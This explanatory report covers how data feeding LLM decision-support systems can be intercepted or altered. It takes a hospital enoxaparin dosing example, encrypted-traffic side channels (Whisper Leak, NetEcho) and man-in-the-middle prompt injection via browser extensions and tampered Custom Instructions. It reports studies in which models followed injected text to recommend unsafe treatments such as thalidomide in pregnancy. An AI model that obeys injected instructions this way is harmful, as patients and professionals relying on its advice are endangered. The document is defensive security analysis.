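# Securing AI decision-support systems against intercepted and altered data

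## What an AI decision-support system is and where its data can be altered

A decision-support system is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Hospitals, power companies and offices used such systems long before the present wave of AI. Most followed fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. Many newer systems use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose. The user types a question, the software collects the records and documents that seem relevant, and the model uses them to write an answer.

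The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers programs that inform or influence a clinician's decision without replacing their judgement. One example is a program that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments. An electricity control room might use a similar program to monitor the loads on power lines and suggest which generator the operator should turn up before a line overheats. A business analysis program might use sales figures and market reports to advise an analyst on whether to order more stock.

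In all of these systems, a person makes the decision but rarely looks at the raw data. An attacker who changes a line load, a sales figure or a patient's weight can therefore change the decision while every part of the software keeps working. Securing such a system means finding each place where someone could read or change the data, and preventing the change or at least detecting it before anyone acts on it.

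### The path of one request

How much the user can see depends on how the developers built the system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, distinguishes plain chatbots from applications with a model inside. A chatbot's user controls everything the model receives. In an application, other software converts the user's input into a query, collects the model's response, processes it and displays the result. A hospital assistant is normally an application of this kind, so when a doctor types one line, the model may receive several pages that the doctor doesn't see.

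Suppose a doctor asks the assistant what dose of enoxaparin, a common blood thinner, to give a patient with a clot in her leg. An attacker could read or change data at nine points on the way to the decision.

1. The doctor's device. The question starts as keystrokes on a ward computer. Anything else running there, such as a rogue browser extension, can read or rewrite it before encryption begins.
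2. The network, between the device and the hospital's server and on every later stretch. With encryption in place, an eavesdropper sees scrambled traffic, plus its size and timing.
3. The intermediary, meaning a service between user and model that decrypts traffic and passes it on. This may be the hospital's own application server, a gateway that filters requests, or a commercial router that chooses among several models. It holds the question in plain text.
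4. Stored measurements and records. The application looks up the patient's weight, kidney function and current drugs and copies them into the model's input.
5. Retrieved documents. Retrieval means fetching documents or records and adding them to the model's input before it answers; here the software fetches passages from dosing guidelines. Someone who gets a false page into the collection gets false text into the model's input. The page can also carry a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker places there so that the model treats it as an instruction.
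6. Memory and standing instructions. Memory consists of notes that an assistant stores about a user or task and reads again in later sessions, so one false note can distort many answers. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, precedes every conversation.
7. The model. Its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, affect every answer to every user, and so does any tampering with them.
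8. The answer on its way back. It usually passes through the same intermediary, where a malicious router could rewrite a correct recommendation.
9. The screen and the human decision. The display can drop or alter a figure, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes it less likely that the doctor will notice.

Some assistants repeat part of this path several times to answer a single question. Moia and colleagues describe agents, systems in which the model works through several steps and chooses actions such as querying a database or running another program. Each such request is a tool call, and each result is new input that someone could have altered. A hospital that runs the model in its own building shortens the network path and relies on fewer suppliers, but its records, guidelines and memory remain as exposed to its own staff as before.

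### A weight of 58 kilograms becomes 85

The hospital's assistant proposes 1 mg of enoxaparin per kilogram of body weight. The US prescribing information, Sanofi-Aventis' *Enoxaparin sodium injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), recommends this dose every 12 hours for a clot in a deep vein. The patient weighs 58 kg, so she should receive 58 mg per injection. An attacker changes the stored weight (point 4) to 85 kg. The assistant still multiplies correctly, but it now proposes 85 mg.

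The dose rises by 27 mg, from 58 mg to 85 mg, an increase of about 47 percent. With two injections a day, she receives 170 mg daily instead of 116 mg. Sanofi-Aventis puts the average length of treatment at 7 days, so she could receive about fourteen wrong injections if nobody weighs her again.

Neither weight would seem unusual to a doctor. Therre, Kindermann and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of reliability of self-reported height and weight*, weighed 730 patients at a German heart clinic and a general practice. The 265 women averaged 76 kg, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 18 kg. The true weight of 58 kg is one standard deviation below that average, and the false weight of 85 kg is half a standard deviation above it. A program that flags unusual weights would therefore be slightly more likely to flag the true weight than the false one. The 85 mg dose would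 look ordinary too, because it is almost exactly what a patient of 84 kg, the average for all 730 patients, should get.

One number is also the other with its digits reversed, so anyone who discovered the change could reasonably mistake it for a typing error and correct it without telling the security team.

The harm that would follow is harder to estimate. Too much enoxaparin can cause bleeding, and according to Sanofi-Aventis, the antidote, protamine, neutralises at most about 60 percent of the drug's activity by one standard measure. *Enoxaparin dosing and associated risk of in-hospital bleeding and death* (2007) provides the best indication of the size of the risk. LaPointe, Chen and colleagues examined the records of 10,687 patients treated for heart attacks or unstable angina, and counted a dose as excessive when it exceeded the recommended one by more than 10 mg. After they adjusted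 for differences between the patients, the odds of major bleeding were 1.43 times as high with an excess dose as with a recommended one, and the odds of death were 1.35 times as high.

Those figures come from an observational study. The overdosed patients were older and smaller than the rest, and adjustment may not remove all of that difference. They also had heart disease rather than leg clots. Still, the excess in the hospital example is well over twice the study's threshold, and small patients like a 58 kg woman were overdosed more often.

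In the same study, 18.7 percent of these patients received too much enoxaparin and 29.2 percent too little, with no known attack. If hospitals today make dosing errors at anything like that rate, a tampered dose could be hard to distinguish from the many accidental errors by its results alone.

### Why integrity matters most for advice

Security engineers usually classify harm to data by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read data. Integrity means that nobody has changed data, or a model, without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it.

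An attacker who copies the patient's record breaches her confidentiality but doesn't change her dose. An attacker who shuts down the assistant makes it unavailable, so the doctor looks up the recommended dose and does the multiplication by hand. Altering the patient's weight data breaches its integrity, and it is the only one of these attacks that leads the doctor to give the wrong dose without realizing it.

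Failures differ in how easily the user can notice them. During an outage, the user gets no answer and knows to look elsewhere. An obviously wrong answer, such as a dose of 580 mg based on a recorded weight of 580 kg, takes some time to resolve and probably leads to an investigation. A plausible wrong answer gives the user no reason to stop. FDA recommends that decision-support software show clinicians any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values so that they can review the basis of a recommendation themselves. This works for an empty field or a weight of 580 kg, but it does little about a false weight of 85 kg, because that value is present, correctly formatted and normal.

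Putting integrity first is harder to justify in an emergency, when a missing answer can do as much damage as a wrong one. Similarly, FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions differently because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Ranking integrity first works best when the person has a few minutes and another source to check. Confidentiality and integrity are also less separate in practice than in their definitions, since an attacker who wants a change to pass unnoticed needs to know what would look normal. Reading the record first makes it much easier to pick a plausible value such as 85.

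In *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security), security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that integrity is the central security problem for anyone building an AI system. He classes most attacks on AI systems as integrity attacks, including prompt injection and stickers that make a driving system misread a road sign. He gives no count, so "most" is his expert judgement. One of his examples, murder by deleting the allergy notes from a medical record, is close to the dose case.

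Schneier also uses "integrity" in a broader sense, which requires data to be correct from the moment it is collected, whatever the cause of an error. A broken scale that reads 27 kg too heavy would then also be an integrity failure. Here, "integrity" means only that data has not been changed without authorisation, and "accuracy" covers the rest. Most security tools protect integrity only in this narrow sense, so a record they protect can still be inaccurate.

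Market pressure does little to protect data from being altered. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that companies have every reason to prevent outages, which directly cost them revenue and customers. They find that confidentiality receives growing attention but integrity receives too little. They discuss altered models, not altered records, but the incentives look much the same for both. A hospital complains at once when its assistant goes down, but it may never find out that it received a wrong but believable dose.

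### What TLS, hashes and digital signatures prove

Three standard tools protect data from being read or changed, and buyers will find all three in a system's documentation. Each provides a narrower guarantee than people generally assume.

TLS uses encryption to protect data sent between two computers on a network, one connection at a time. Web browsers use it for every address that begins with "https". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, issued the current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, as *RFC 9846* in May 2026. TLS is designed to ensure that the user's computer has reached the intended server, that only the two ends of the connection can read the data, and that neither end will accept altered data without detecting the change, even if an attacker controls the whole network between them. The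 server always proves its identity, but proving the user's identity is optional. TLS does not hide the length of messages, which leaves a side channel, meaning that information can leak through size, timing or other by-products rather than content.

TLS protects a single connection between two ends, but most decision-support systems use several connections in a row. A doctor's computer, for example, opens a TLS connection to an intermediary, which has to decrypt the doctor's question to add the patient's weight or choose a model. The intermediary then encrypts the new, longer text and sends it to the model's server over a separate TLS connection. Even if both connections fully meet the TLS standard, the text is unencrypted in the intermediary's memory between them, and anyone who controls that machine can read or edit it.

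Neither connection checks that the text leaving the intermediary matches the text that came in. The two usually should differ, because adding material is part of the intermediary's job, so a dishonest edit is hard to tell from a legitimate one. The padlock in the doctor's browser looks the same in both cases.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. Software computes a record's hash, stores it, and computes it again later. If the two hashes match, the record is almost certainly unchanged. Changing 58 to 85 produces a completely different hash, so the comparison would catch the attack unless the attacker could also replace the stored hash with one computed from the false record. A hash also doesn't show who wrote the record or whether it was originally correct.

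A digital signature is a value that lets anyone check who issued a piece of data and whether it has changed since. The issuer creates the signature with a secret key, and others verify it with a matching public key. If the ward's scale signed each reading, an attacker who changed 58 to 85 in the record could not produce a valid signature for the new value, because the scale's secret key is not in the record system.

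A signature from the scale would defeat the attack in the hospital example, provided the assistant's software checks it and rejects any reading without a valid one. It would not help if a nurse typed the wrong weight, 85, into a form and the record system signed the entry, because the signature would still be valid. Anyone who stole the secret key could also sign false readings. The software would accept an old reading taken before the patient lost weight, or a genuine reading from another patient, unless the signature also covered the time and the patient's identity. The protection ends once the software has verified the weight and copied it into the model's input as ordinary text, because the scale's signature does not cover the prompt or the dose the model returns.

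### Who might alter the data, and what access they need

An outsider has no account at the hospital and no contract with it. On the network (point 2), TLS leaves an outsider with little more than the size and timing of messages. To get further, the outsider has to steal a password, infect a ward computer or exploit a flaw in exposed software. An outsider can tamper with retrieved documents (point 5) without breaking in. If the assistant searches the open web or reads incoming mail, the outsider only has to publish a page or send a letter and wait for the software to fetch it.

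Suppliers already have access, because the service depends on it. The company that runs the intermediary handles questions and answers in plain text (points 3 and 8), the company that hosts the model controls its weights (point 7), and the vendor of the record system may be able to log in for maintenance (point 4). Even an honest supplier may pass on a weakness. Moia and colleagues cite a fault in open-source software that ChatGPT relied on, which exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. Nobody altered the data in that case, but a component that can leak unencrypted data may also be able to change it, and every customer of the same supplier shares the exposure.

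An insider has a valid account and a reason to misuse it. Banerjee and Aarne stress that insiders know the internal systems and the gaps in their monitoring, and that the main deterrent is the prospect of prosecution. To change the weight in the hospital example, an insider needs only a login with permission to edit weights, which many ward staff must have to do their jobs. The system then logs the change as a permitted edit by an authorized user. An outsider with a stolen password leaves the same record, so the log will not always show which kind of attacker made the change.

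A state can combine all these routes. Banerjee and Aarne say it can break into networks, recruit insiders, compromise suppliers, deceive staff and use zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. The diplomatic consequences of being caught hold a state back, as does a limited stock of zero-days that it may not want to use on a minor target. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely attackers of AI models and insiders moderately likely.

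That ranking is for the most advanced models, and a hospital should not adopt it unchanged. A state has an obvious interest in attacking a power grid but hardly any in altering one patient's recorded weight, unless the patient is important. For most hospitals, insiders and stolen passwords seem more pressing.

Banerjee and Aarne also leave criminals out of their main list because, they argue, corrupting a model takes a lot of skill and brings in little money compared with ransomware or theft. This seems right for models. But altering one sales figure or supplier's price in a database takes far less skill, and it could pay quite well where an assistant's advice influences purchases or trades.

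## Limiting what an eavesdropper learns from encrypted conversations

TLS hides the content of a conversation, but not the size and timing of each packet, the unit in which data crosses a network. The way most language models send their answers makes packet size and timing unusually informative.

### How an encrypted answer gives away its length

The ciphers that TLS normally uses encrypt each byte of text as one byte and add a fixed overhead, C. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C. If C is 22 bytes, a packet carrying "no" measures 24 bytes and one carrying "yes" measures 25. An eavesdropper who knows that the answer must be one or the other can tell which it is without breaking the encryption.

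Most AI services stream a language model's answer, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. Each token often travels in its own packet, so an eavesdropper can work out the length of each token, whereas a long answer sent in one piece would reveal only its total length. In an example from *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, by the network company Cloudflare, a model answers a question about Portugal. The first packet is 95 bytes and carries "Port", and the second is 93 bytes and carries "ug". Subtracting the 91 bytes of wrapping from each packet gives token lengths of 4 and 2, and the same subtraction works for the rest of the answer. Many phrases begin with tokens of those lengths, but far fewer sensible paragraphs match a sequence of two hundred token lengths.

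Response timing also leaks information. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. Predictable text therefore comes out faster than surprising text. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used these timing differences to learn about the content of encrypted messages. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that speculative decoding makes models two to five times faster, so providers are unlikely to give it up.

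Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky of Ben Gurion University published the original token-length attack in 2024, using language models trained to reconstruct sentences from a sequence of token lengths. According to Cloudflare, the attack reconstructed 29 percent of answers and inferred the topic of 55 percent in ideal conditions; *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives 27 and 53 percent. When Cloudflare's engineers tried the attack on other prompts and models, its accuracy varied enormously. An attacker also cannot tell a correct reconstruction from a fluent but wrong one. Several providers responded by disguising their packet sizes, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the original attack as ineffective under current conditions. Later attacks use the information that these defenses leave exposed.

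### Whisper Leak: recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, studied whether an observer could tell that a conversation was about one chosen subject, which is easier than reconstructing its text. The observer might be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, and can record packets but not decrypt or change them.

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their subject. They asked each of 28 models about it in 100 different wordings, 100 times per wording, then asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They recorded the packet sizes and the time between packets. They trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones, on the recordings from 80 of the wordings and the unrelated questions, and kept the other 20 wordings for testing. An attacker would have to repeat this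 work for every topic and every model of interest.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined them into one score (the area under the precision-recall curve), which is 100 percent for a perfect classifier. The attack scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models. They report 98 percent for those 17, but only 13 models reach that score in their results table. The attack's lowest score was 71 percent, on Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the attack scored 100 percent using sizes alone and at most 64 percent using timing alone.

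In real traffic, sensitive conversations would be rare, so they also projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic, such as a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. For 17 models, the projection gives 100 percent precision at 20 percent recall, so the observer would correctly flag 20 of the 100 conversations, with no false alarms, and miss the other 80. For eight of those models, the observer could find 50 with no false alarms. With OpenAI's o1-mini, precision at 50 percent recall is 10.5 percent, so finding 50 would mean flagging about 476 conversations.

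These projections are uncertain, as McDonald and Bar Or themselves say. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true rate could still be two or three per 10,000 conversations, enough to produce a few hundred false alarms alongside the 20 correct detections. The unrelated questions were also easy to distinguish from the target topic, because they came from Quora users asking about subjects such as rainbows and coding courses. A bank's staff routinely ask about tax evasion and sanctions, and answers on those subjects might produce traffic much more like the target's. The projections could also understate the risk, since accuracy kept rising as the classifiers received more training data, and a real observer could watch several exchanges by the same person.

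### NetEcho: reconstructing the conversation

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover both the question and the answer. They sorted language-model services into seven kinds of deployment and attacked six. They did not attack the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on their own sites, where an observer sees only large, padded packets.

The attacker needs to know which model is running, have an account on the same application, and have a fair idea of what people ask it. Before the attack, the attacker puts thousands of similar questions to the application and stores each conversation with its traffic pattern. After capturing a victim's traffic, the attacker uses a classifier to pick the likely topic and retrieves the stored conversations with the most similar patterns. A language model on the attacker's own machine then writes a similar answer, using only tokens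 whose lengths fit the captured packets. Another model generates guesses at the victim's question. The attacker sends these guesses to the real application, keeps the one that produces traffic closest to the victim's, and repeats this up to three times.

Choosing among ten possible topics in each field, Zhang and colleagues identified the right one in 73 to 98 percent of medical conversations and 81 to 93 percent of legal ones, depending on the deployment. They also reconstructed the text and scored its similarity to the original, averaging measures of spelling, wording and meaning. On medical data, the scores were about 65 percent for answers and 80 percent for questions. On legal data, they were about 80 percent for answers and 55 percent for questions. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it reached 50 percent similarity, and 95 percent of attempts did. They reported that attacking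 1,200 conversations took $55 in fees and about 150 hours on graphics processors.

The medical result is weaker than it looks. All the medical questions followed one template, a patient's symptoms with a list of possible diseases. The stored questions that the attacker retrieved were already about 80 percent similar to the victim's, and reconstruction improved the similarity by only about 5 percent. The average stored conversation would have passed the 50 percent threshold without reconstruction, so a "success" may mean little more than finding the right topic. The legal answers are better evidence, because reconstruction raised their similarity from about 63 to 80 percent.

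For hospitals, the most useful finding is that an application built on another company's model can lose that company's protection against eavesdroppers. The model's provider may pad the packets it sends to the hospital's server to hide their size, but the server removes the padding and sends each token to the doctor's browser in a new packet, which common web frameworks did not pad. On medical data, Zhang and colleagues identified the topic 73 percent of the time from direct connections to GPT-4o and 92 percent of the time from a chatbot they had built on GPT-4o. They name Glass Health, a diagnosis service for clinicians, as an example of this kind of deployment, although they did not attack it.

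### What the defences achieve and cost

Padding adds random characters to each packet. Batching holds tokens back and sends several together. Filler packets contain nothing useful and travel among the real ones. A service can also turn streaming off and send the finished answer all at once. McDonald and Bar Or compared the first three defenses on GPT-4o mini because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

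| Defence | What an observer can still use | Whisper Leak score, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Timing, and sizes over a long stretch | 97.5% → 92.9% | A little extra data |
| Groups of five tokens | Size and timing of each group | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Filler packets | Real packets, hidden among false ones | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
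| No streaming | Total length and total time | Not measured | The user waits for the whole answer |

A classifier that scores near 93 percent is much less useful to an observer than one that scores 98 percent. The classifier scored 93.4 percent against Microsoft's hosted version of GPT-4o mini in the main test, before any padding. In the projection to 10,000 unrelated conversations per target, if an observer had tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations, 98 of every 100 conversations the classifier flagged would have been unrelated. An observer trying to catch only a twentieth would still have made no mistakes, so some risk remains.

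How well padding works depends on how much the timing reveals. If padding hides all the token lengths, the figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that topic recognition for GPT-4o falls to about 11 percent, roughly the rate of random guessing among ten topics. For DeepSeek, whose model generates several tokens at a time in groupings that reveal information, it stays between 54 and 73 percent.

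Grouping tokens helped most models considerably, but not all of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, and McDonald and Bar Or still scored 84 percent against it. Adding filler packets helps only if there are many of them. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, adding up to 20 percent more packets usually made little difference, while doubling the number of packets cut topic recognition to between 12 and 39 percent.

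Turning off streaming removes the most information, and Microsoft recommends it to worried users. The total length and response time can still leak information. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which the total response time revealed the language of a translation. In decision support, waiting for the complete answer is often acceptable. A dosing recommendation is a few sentences long, and a doctor should not act on half of it. The server could also pad the finished answer to one of a few standard sizes, which would hide most of the remaining information. For long reports, where users would resent the delay, using both padding and grouping seems like the reasonable compromise.

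### Which providers have acted, and whether the fixes hold

Cloudflare added random padding to its own model service in 2024 and to a gateway that customers can place in front of other providers' models. After Microsoft's warning, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure cloud in October. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, though McDonald and Bar Or suspect this was for smoother display. Some providers declined to change anything and others never replied. In *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, iTnews found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

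A customer can undo some of this protection. According to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of OpenAI's programming documentation, padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. The setting also appears in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference that now covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone assessing a system should ask how the developers set it. Because padding is on by default and Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAI's direct connection as unpadded, the NetEcho figures for that connection may be out of date.

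Evidence that the fixes work comes mainly from the companies that made them. Microsoft tested Azure's padding and concluded that the attack no longer posed a practical risk. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) shows that unprotected streams still leak. The researchers recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. From the traffic alone, they identified the model 97.7 percent of the time and the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, 76.7 percent of the time. Guessing among the six request types would be right about 17 percent of the time. But they ran the models on their own server and told the classifier in advance which models and request types were possible. They did not test any provider's deployed fix.

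Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies and found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks. *SkillWatermark* describes an attack that plants instructions in the assistant's input to shape the traffic into patterns an observer can recognise, so it does not depend on training a classifier for a fixed set of questions. A hospital can partly test its own defences by recording the packets between a ward computer and its server, then checking whether packet sizes change with the words on the screen.

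### What an eavesdropper gains from a hospital or ministry

Someone on a ward's Wi-Fi might learn that a particular computer received an answer about HIV treatment at 10:40. If they also know which patient was in the room, they have learned something very private. This is harder for an observer outside the building, because a central server may mix the traffic of hundreds of staff.

A ministry has more to fear from the outside observer. A foreign state with access to an internet provider could train a classifier to recognize encrypted conversations about one subject, such as sanctions or a currency devaluation, and watch for a burst of questions about it. The burst would be informative even if the state could not read any of the text. The pattern of an AI agent's requests can also reveal what kind of task it is doing. Pouryousef and colleagues identified which of ten kinds of task an agent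 was doing with up to 90.7 percent accuracy.

Encryption hides exact figures much better than it hides the subject of a conversation. In the enoxaparin example, "58" and "85" have the same number of characters, so packets carrying them are the same size. An eavesdropper might work out that the doctor had asked about a blood thinner but would have little chance of reading the patient's weight from the traffic.

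None of these methods lets the eavesdropper change an answer, because TLS detects altered packets. An active attacker could block or delay packets, but the doctor would see a missing or delayed answer, not a false one. To change 58 mg to 85 mg, the attacker would need access to the data where it is unencrypted. Traffic patterns can still help an attacker prepare by showing which model a hospital uses and when staff rely on it.

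## Making sure the user's question reaches the model unchanged

TLS protects a question in transit, so an attacker who wants to change it has to reach it on the user's device or inside a service that decrypts it. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on people who write software with ChatGPT. The researchers judged tampering with encrypted traffic very hard and attacked through browser extensions and stolen accounts instead.

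### Where the text can change

Many browser extensions, which are small programs that add features such as ad blocking to a web browser, have to read and change web pages. The box where a user types a question is part of a web page, so an extension can read or rewrite the text in it. The browser-security company LayerX demonstrated this on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, using an extension that had asked for no special permissions. The extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab, sent its own question, copied the answer to an outside server and deleted the conversation from the user's history.

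An extension can also alter the question after the user presses Enter, by replacing the standard browser function that the page calls to send data. The screen still shows the original question, but the server receives an altered one over a validly encrypted connection. Malware on the device can do all of this and more, because it can change the browser itself.

Attackers can also target the application behind the browser. Moia and colleagues note that such applications have the same weaknesses as ordinary software, including compromised plugins that developers use and poor input checks that let an outsider run commands on a server. An attacker who controls the application server can alter every user's questions, even those sent from uncompromised computers.

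An attacker with a stolen password may be able to change what the model receives without altering the question the user types. ChatGPT has a setting called Custom Instructions, text that a user writes once and ChatGPT adds to every question. In June 2025, Ryu and colleagues found that anyone logged in to the account could change this text and that ChatGPT did not notify the owner, even if the change came from another continent.

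### Why the reply looks authentic

Suppose the doctor asks for an enoxaparin dose, and an extension adds a sentence saying a nurse has just reweighed the patient at 85 kg. The model proposes 85 mg. The answer comes from the right model in its usual style, and the arithmetic is correct for the question it received. If the provider signed its answers, the signature would also be valid.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) write in *Injecting Falsehoods* that business systems often verify that an answer came from the real model but leave the question unsigned. They explain that an attacker might add a line to the question and leave the rest unchanged so that the answer stays on topic and the user has less reason to suspect anything.

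Ryu and colleagues tested whether people notice the results by giving programming tasks to 21 people with experience in programming and security. Of the 13 using a browser with the malicious extension, 10 missed the security flaws that the attack had put into their code, as did 7 of the 8 with altered Custom Instructions. The groups were small, and a flaw in code may be harder to spot than a wrong dose, but the participants had relevant training.

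### How often an altered question produces a wrong answer

Fastowski and colleagues give a formal definition of the attack. Let *q* be a question with one correct answer *a*, let *g* be the model, and let χ be the process that alters the question. The function Φ(*q*, *x*) equals 1 if *x* is a correct answer to *q*, and 0 otherwise. Then χ is a man-in-the-middle attack if

Φ(*q*, *g*(χ(*q*))) ≠ Φ(*q*, *a*).

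The right-hand side is always 1 because *a* is correct. So the attack succeeds when the left-hand side is 0, that is, when the model's answer to the altered question is wrong for the original one.

The researchers tested three kinds of alteration. One of their example questions is who won the Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. The correct answer is Barbara McClintock.

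- A misleading instruction tells the model to answer wrongly. It named Albert Einstein.
- False context puts an untrue sentence before the question, here that Marie Curie won the prize. The model named Marie Curie.
- Irrelevant text puts a sentence about some other question in the same place, simply to confuse the model.

The test set had 3,000 questions, 1,000 from each of three public quiz collections. GPT-4o wrote a true sentence containing each answer, and the researchers made it false by swapping in another answer of the same type, such as replacing Portugal with Spain in a sentence about Angola's independence. They asked seven models each question ten times and took each model's most common answer. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly before any alteration.

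| Model | Misleading instruction | False context | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 30% | 18% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Average of all seven | 55% | 43% | 26% |

The percentages are the share of answers that became wrong, averaged over the three collections. The 85 percent that Fastowski and colleagues highlight comes from one model and one attack. They suggest that GPT-4o mini did so badly because it follows instructions well, and the attack instructed it to answer wrongly. An attacker who uses this method can't choose the error, and an answer as odd as Einstein for a genetics prize would make many users suspicious.

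False context is closer than irrelevant context to what an attacker would want, because it steers the model toward a particular wrong answer. But GPT-4o gave wrong answers no more often after a false sentence than after an irrelevant one. Some of those errors may be ordinary variation, since a model can get a hard question right once and miss it the next time.

An attacker can probably corrupt professional advice more easily than quiz answers. GPT-4o had learned in training who won the Nobel prize, so it had knowledge that contradicted the false sentence. No model has learned what a particular patient weighs, so nothing in its training contradicts 85 kg. General medical knowledge, such as the usual dose per kilogram, is more like a quiz fact, and a strong model may well resist a false statement about it.

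### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and its answer is uncertain when it spreads the probability over many tokens. Fastowski and colleagues found that answers given under attack were often more uncertain than normal ones. One of their three measures of uncertainty, perplexity, equals 1 when the model is completely certain. For GPT-4o on one quiz collection, perplexity rose from 1.05 to 1.55 when they added the misleading instruction. They trained classifiers on the three measures to tell answers given under attack from normal ones.

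They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms as the detection threshold changes. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 50 percent and a perfect detector scores 100. The average AUC across models was 94.8 percent for misleading instructions, 86.7 percent for false context and 89 percent for irrelevant text.

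For each of those figures, the researchers trained the classifier on the one attack it would face. A hospital wouldn't know which attack to expect, and a classifier trained on all three attacks did worse.

AUC also doesn't account for the base rate, which is the share of questions that are altered. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of altered questions and wrongly flags 10 percent of normal ones. If one question in 1,000 is altered, 10,000 questions will produce 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and staff would soon stop paying attention to them.

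The more serious weakness is that a model can be wrong with low uncertainty. False context fooled Phi-3.5-mini about 70 percent of the time, yet by one measure its answers were slightly less uncertain than normal on all three quiz collections. The false sentence supplies an answer that the model only has to copy. A false weight would probably work the same way, because multiplying 85 by 1 involves little uncertainty. Fastowski and colleagues leave open what happens when attackers design their text to keep uncertainty low. The method seems worth having as an extra signal because it takes little computation, provided the model provider reveals the token probabilities, but it is best at catching crude attacks.

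### Altered questions in medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on medical conversations. They wrote 12 six-turn scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment and then asks whether it is safe. At the third turn, their software added text promoting an unsafe treatment to the patient's message. In some scenarios, the text used the patient's details to make a weak remedy such as red ginseng sound reasonable. For the most dangerous drugs, it cited invented research reviews or guidelines.

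Five doctors rated the possible harm as moderate for ginseng taken for diabetes, high for oxycodone (a strong opioid) taken for a severe cough, and extremely high for thalidomide (which causes severe birth defects) taken during pregnancy.

The researchers ran each scenario three times with the added text and three times without it on each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, for a total of 216 dialogues. At the fourth turn, where the model makes its main recommendation, the models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 altered dialogues (94.4 percent) and 4 of 108 unaltered ones. GPT-4o mini and Gemini recommended it in every altered dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku recommended it in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

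Two turns later, 75 of the 108 altered dialogues still contained the unsafe advice. For opioids, the advice persisted in 18 of 36 altered dialogues, but the attack explains only part of this, because 10 of 36 normal dialogues also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice by then.

Severity of harm made little difference. Lee and colleagues report success in 27 of 27 moderate-harm dialogues, 42 of 45 high-harm ones and 33 of 36 extremely high-harm ones. The last two figures appear to be swapped, because the study lists four high-harm scenarios (36 dialogues) and five extremely high-harm ones (45 dialogues). Both rates are above 90 percent either way.

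These were small, cheap models, so in October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three of the strongest models then available. This time, code in the browser added hidden instructions to the patient's first message, much as a malicious extension would. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None did so without the added text. With so few runs, even a model that failed every time could have a true failure rate as low as about one half, and all three companies have since released newer models. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that only weak models are vulnerable.

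No clinician read the advice in these experiments. A doctor would almost certainly reject thalidomide for a pregnant woman, so the most alarming result is also the one a professional is most likely to catch. Many more doctors would miss an 85 mg dose of enoxaparin. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main defence is to prevent the insertion, because altered recommendations are hard to distinguish from normal ones.

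### Extensions that people had already installed

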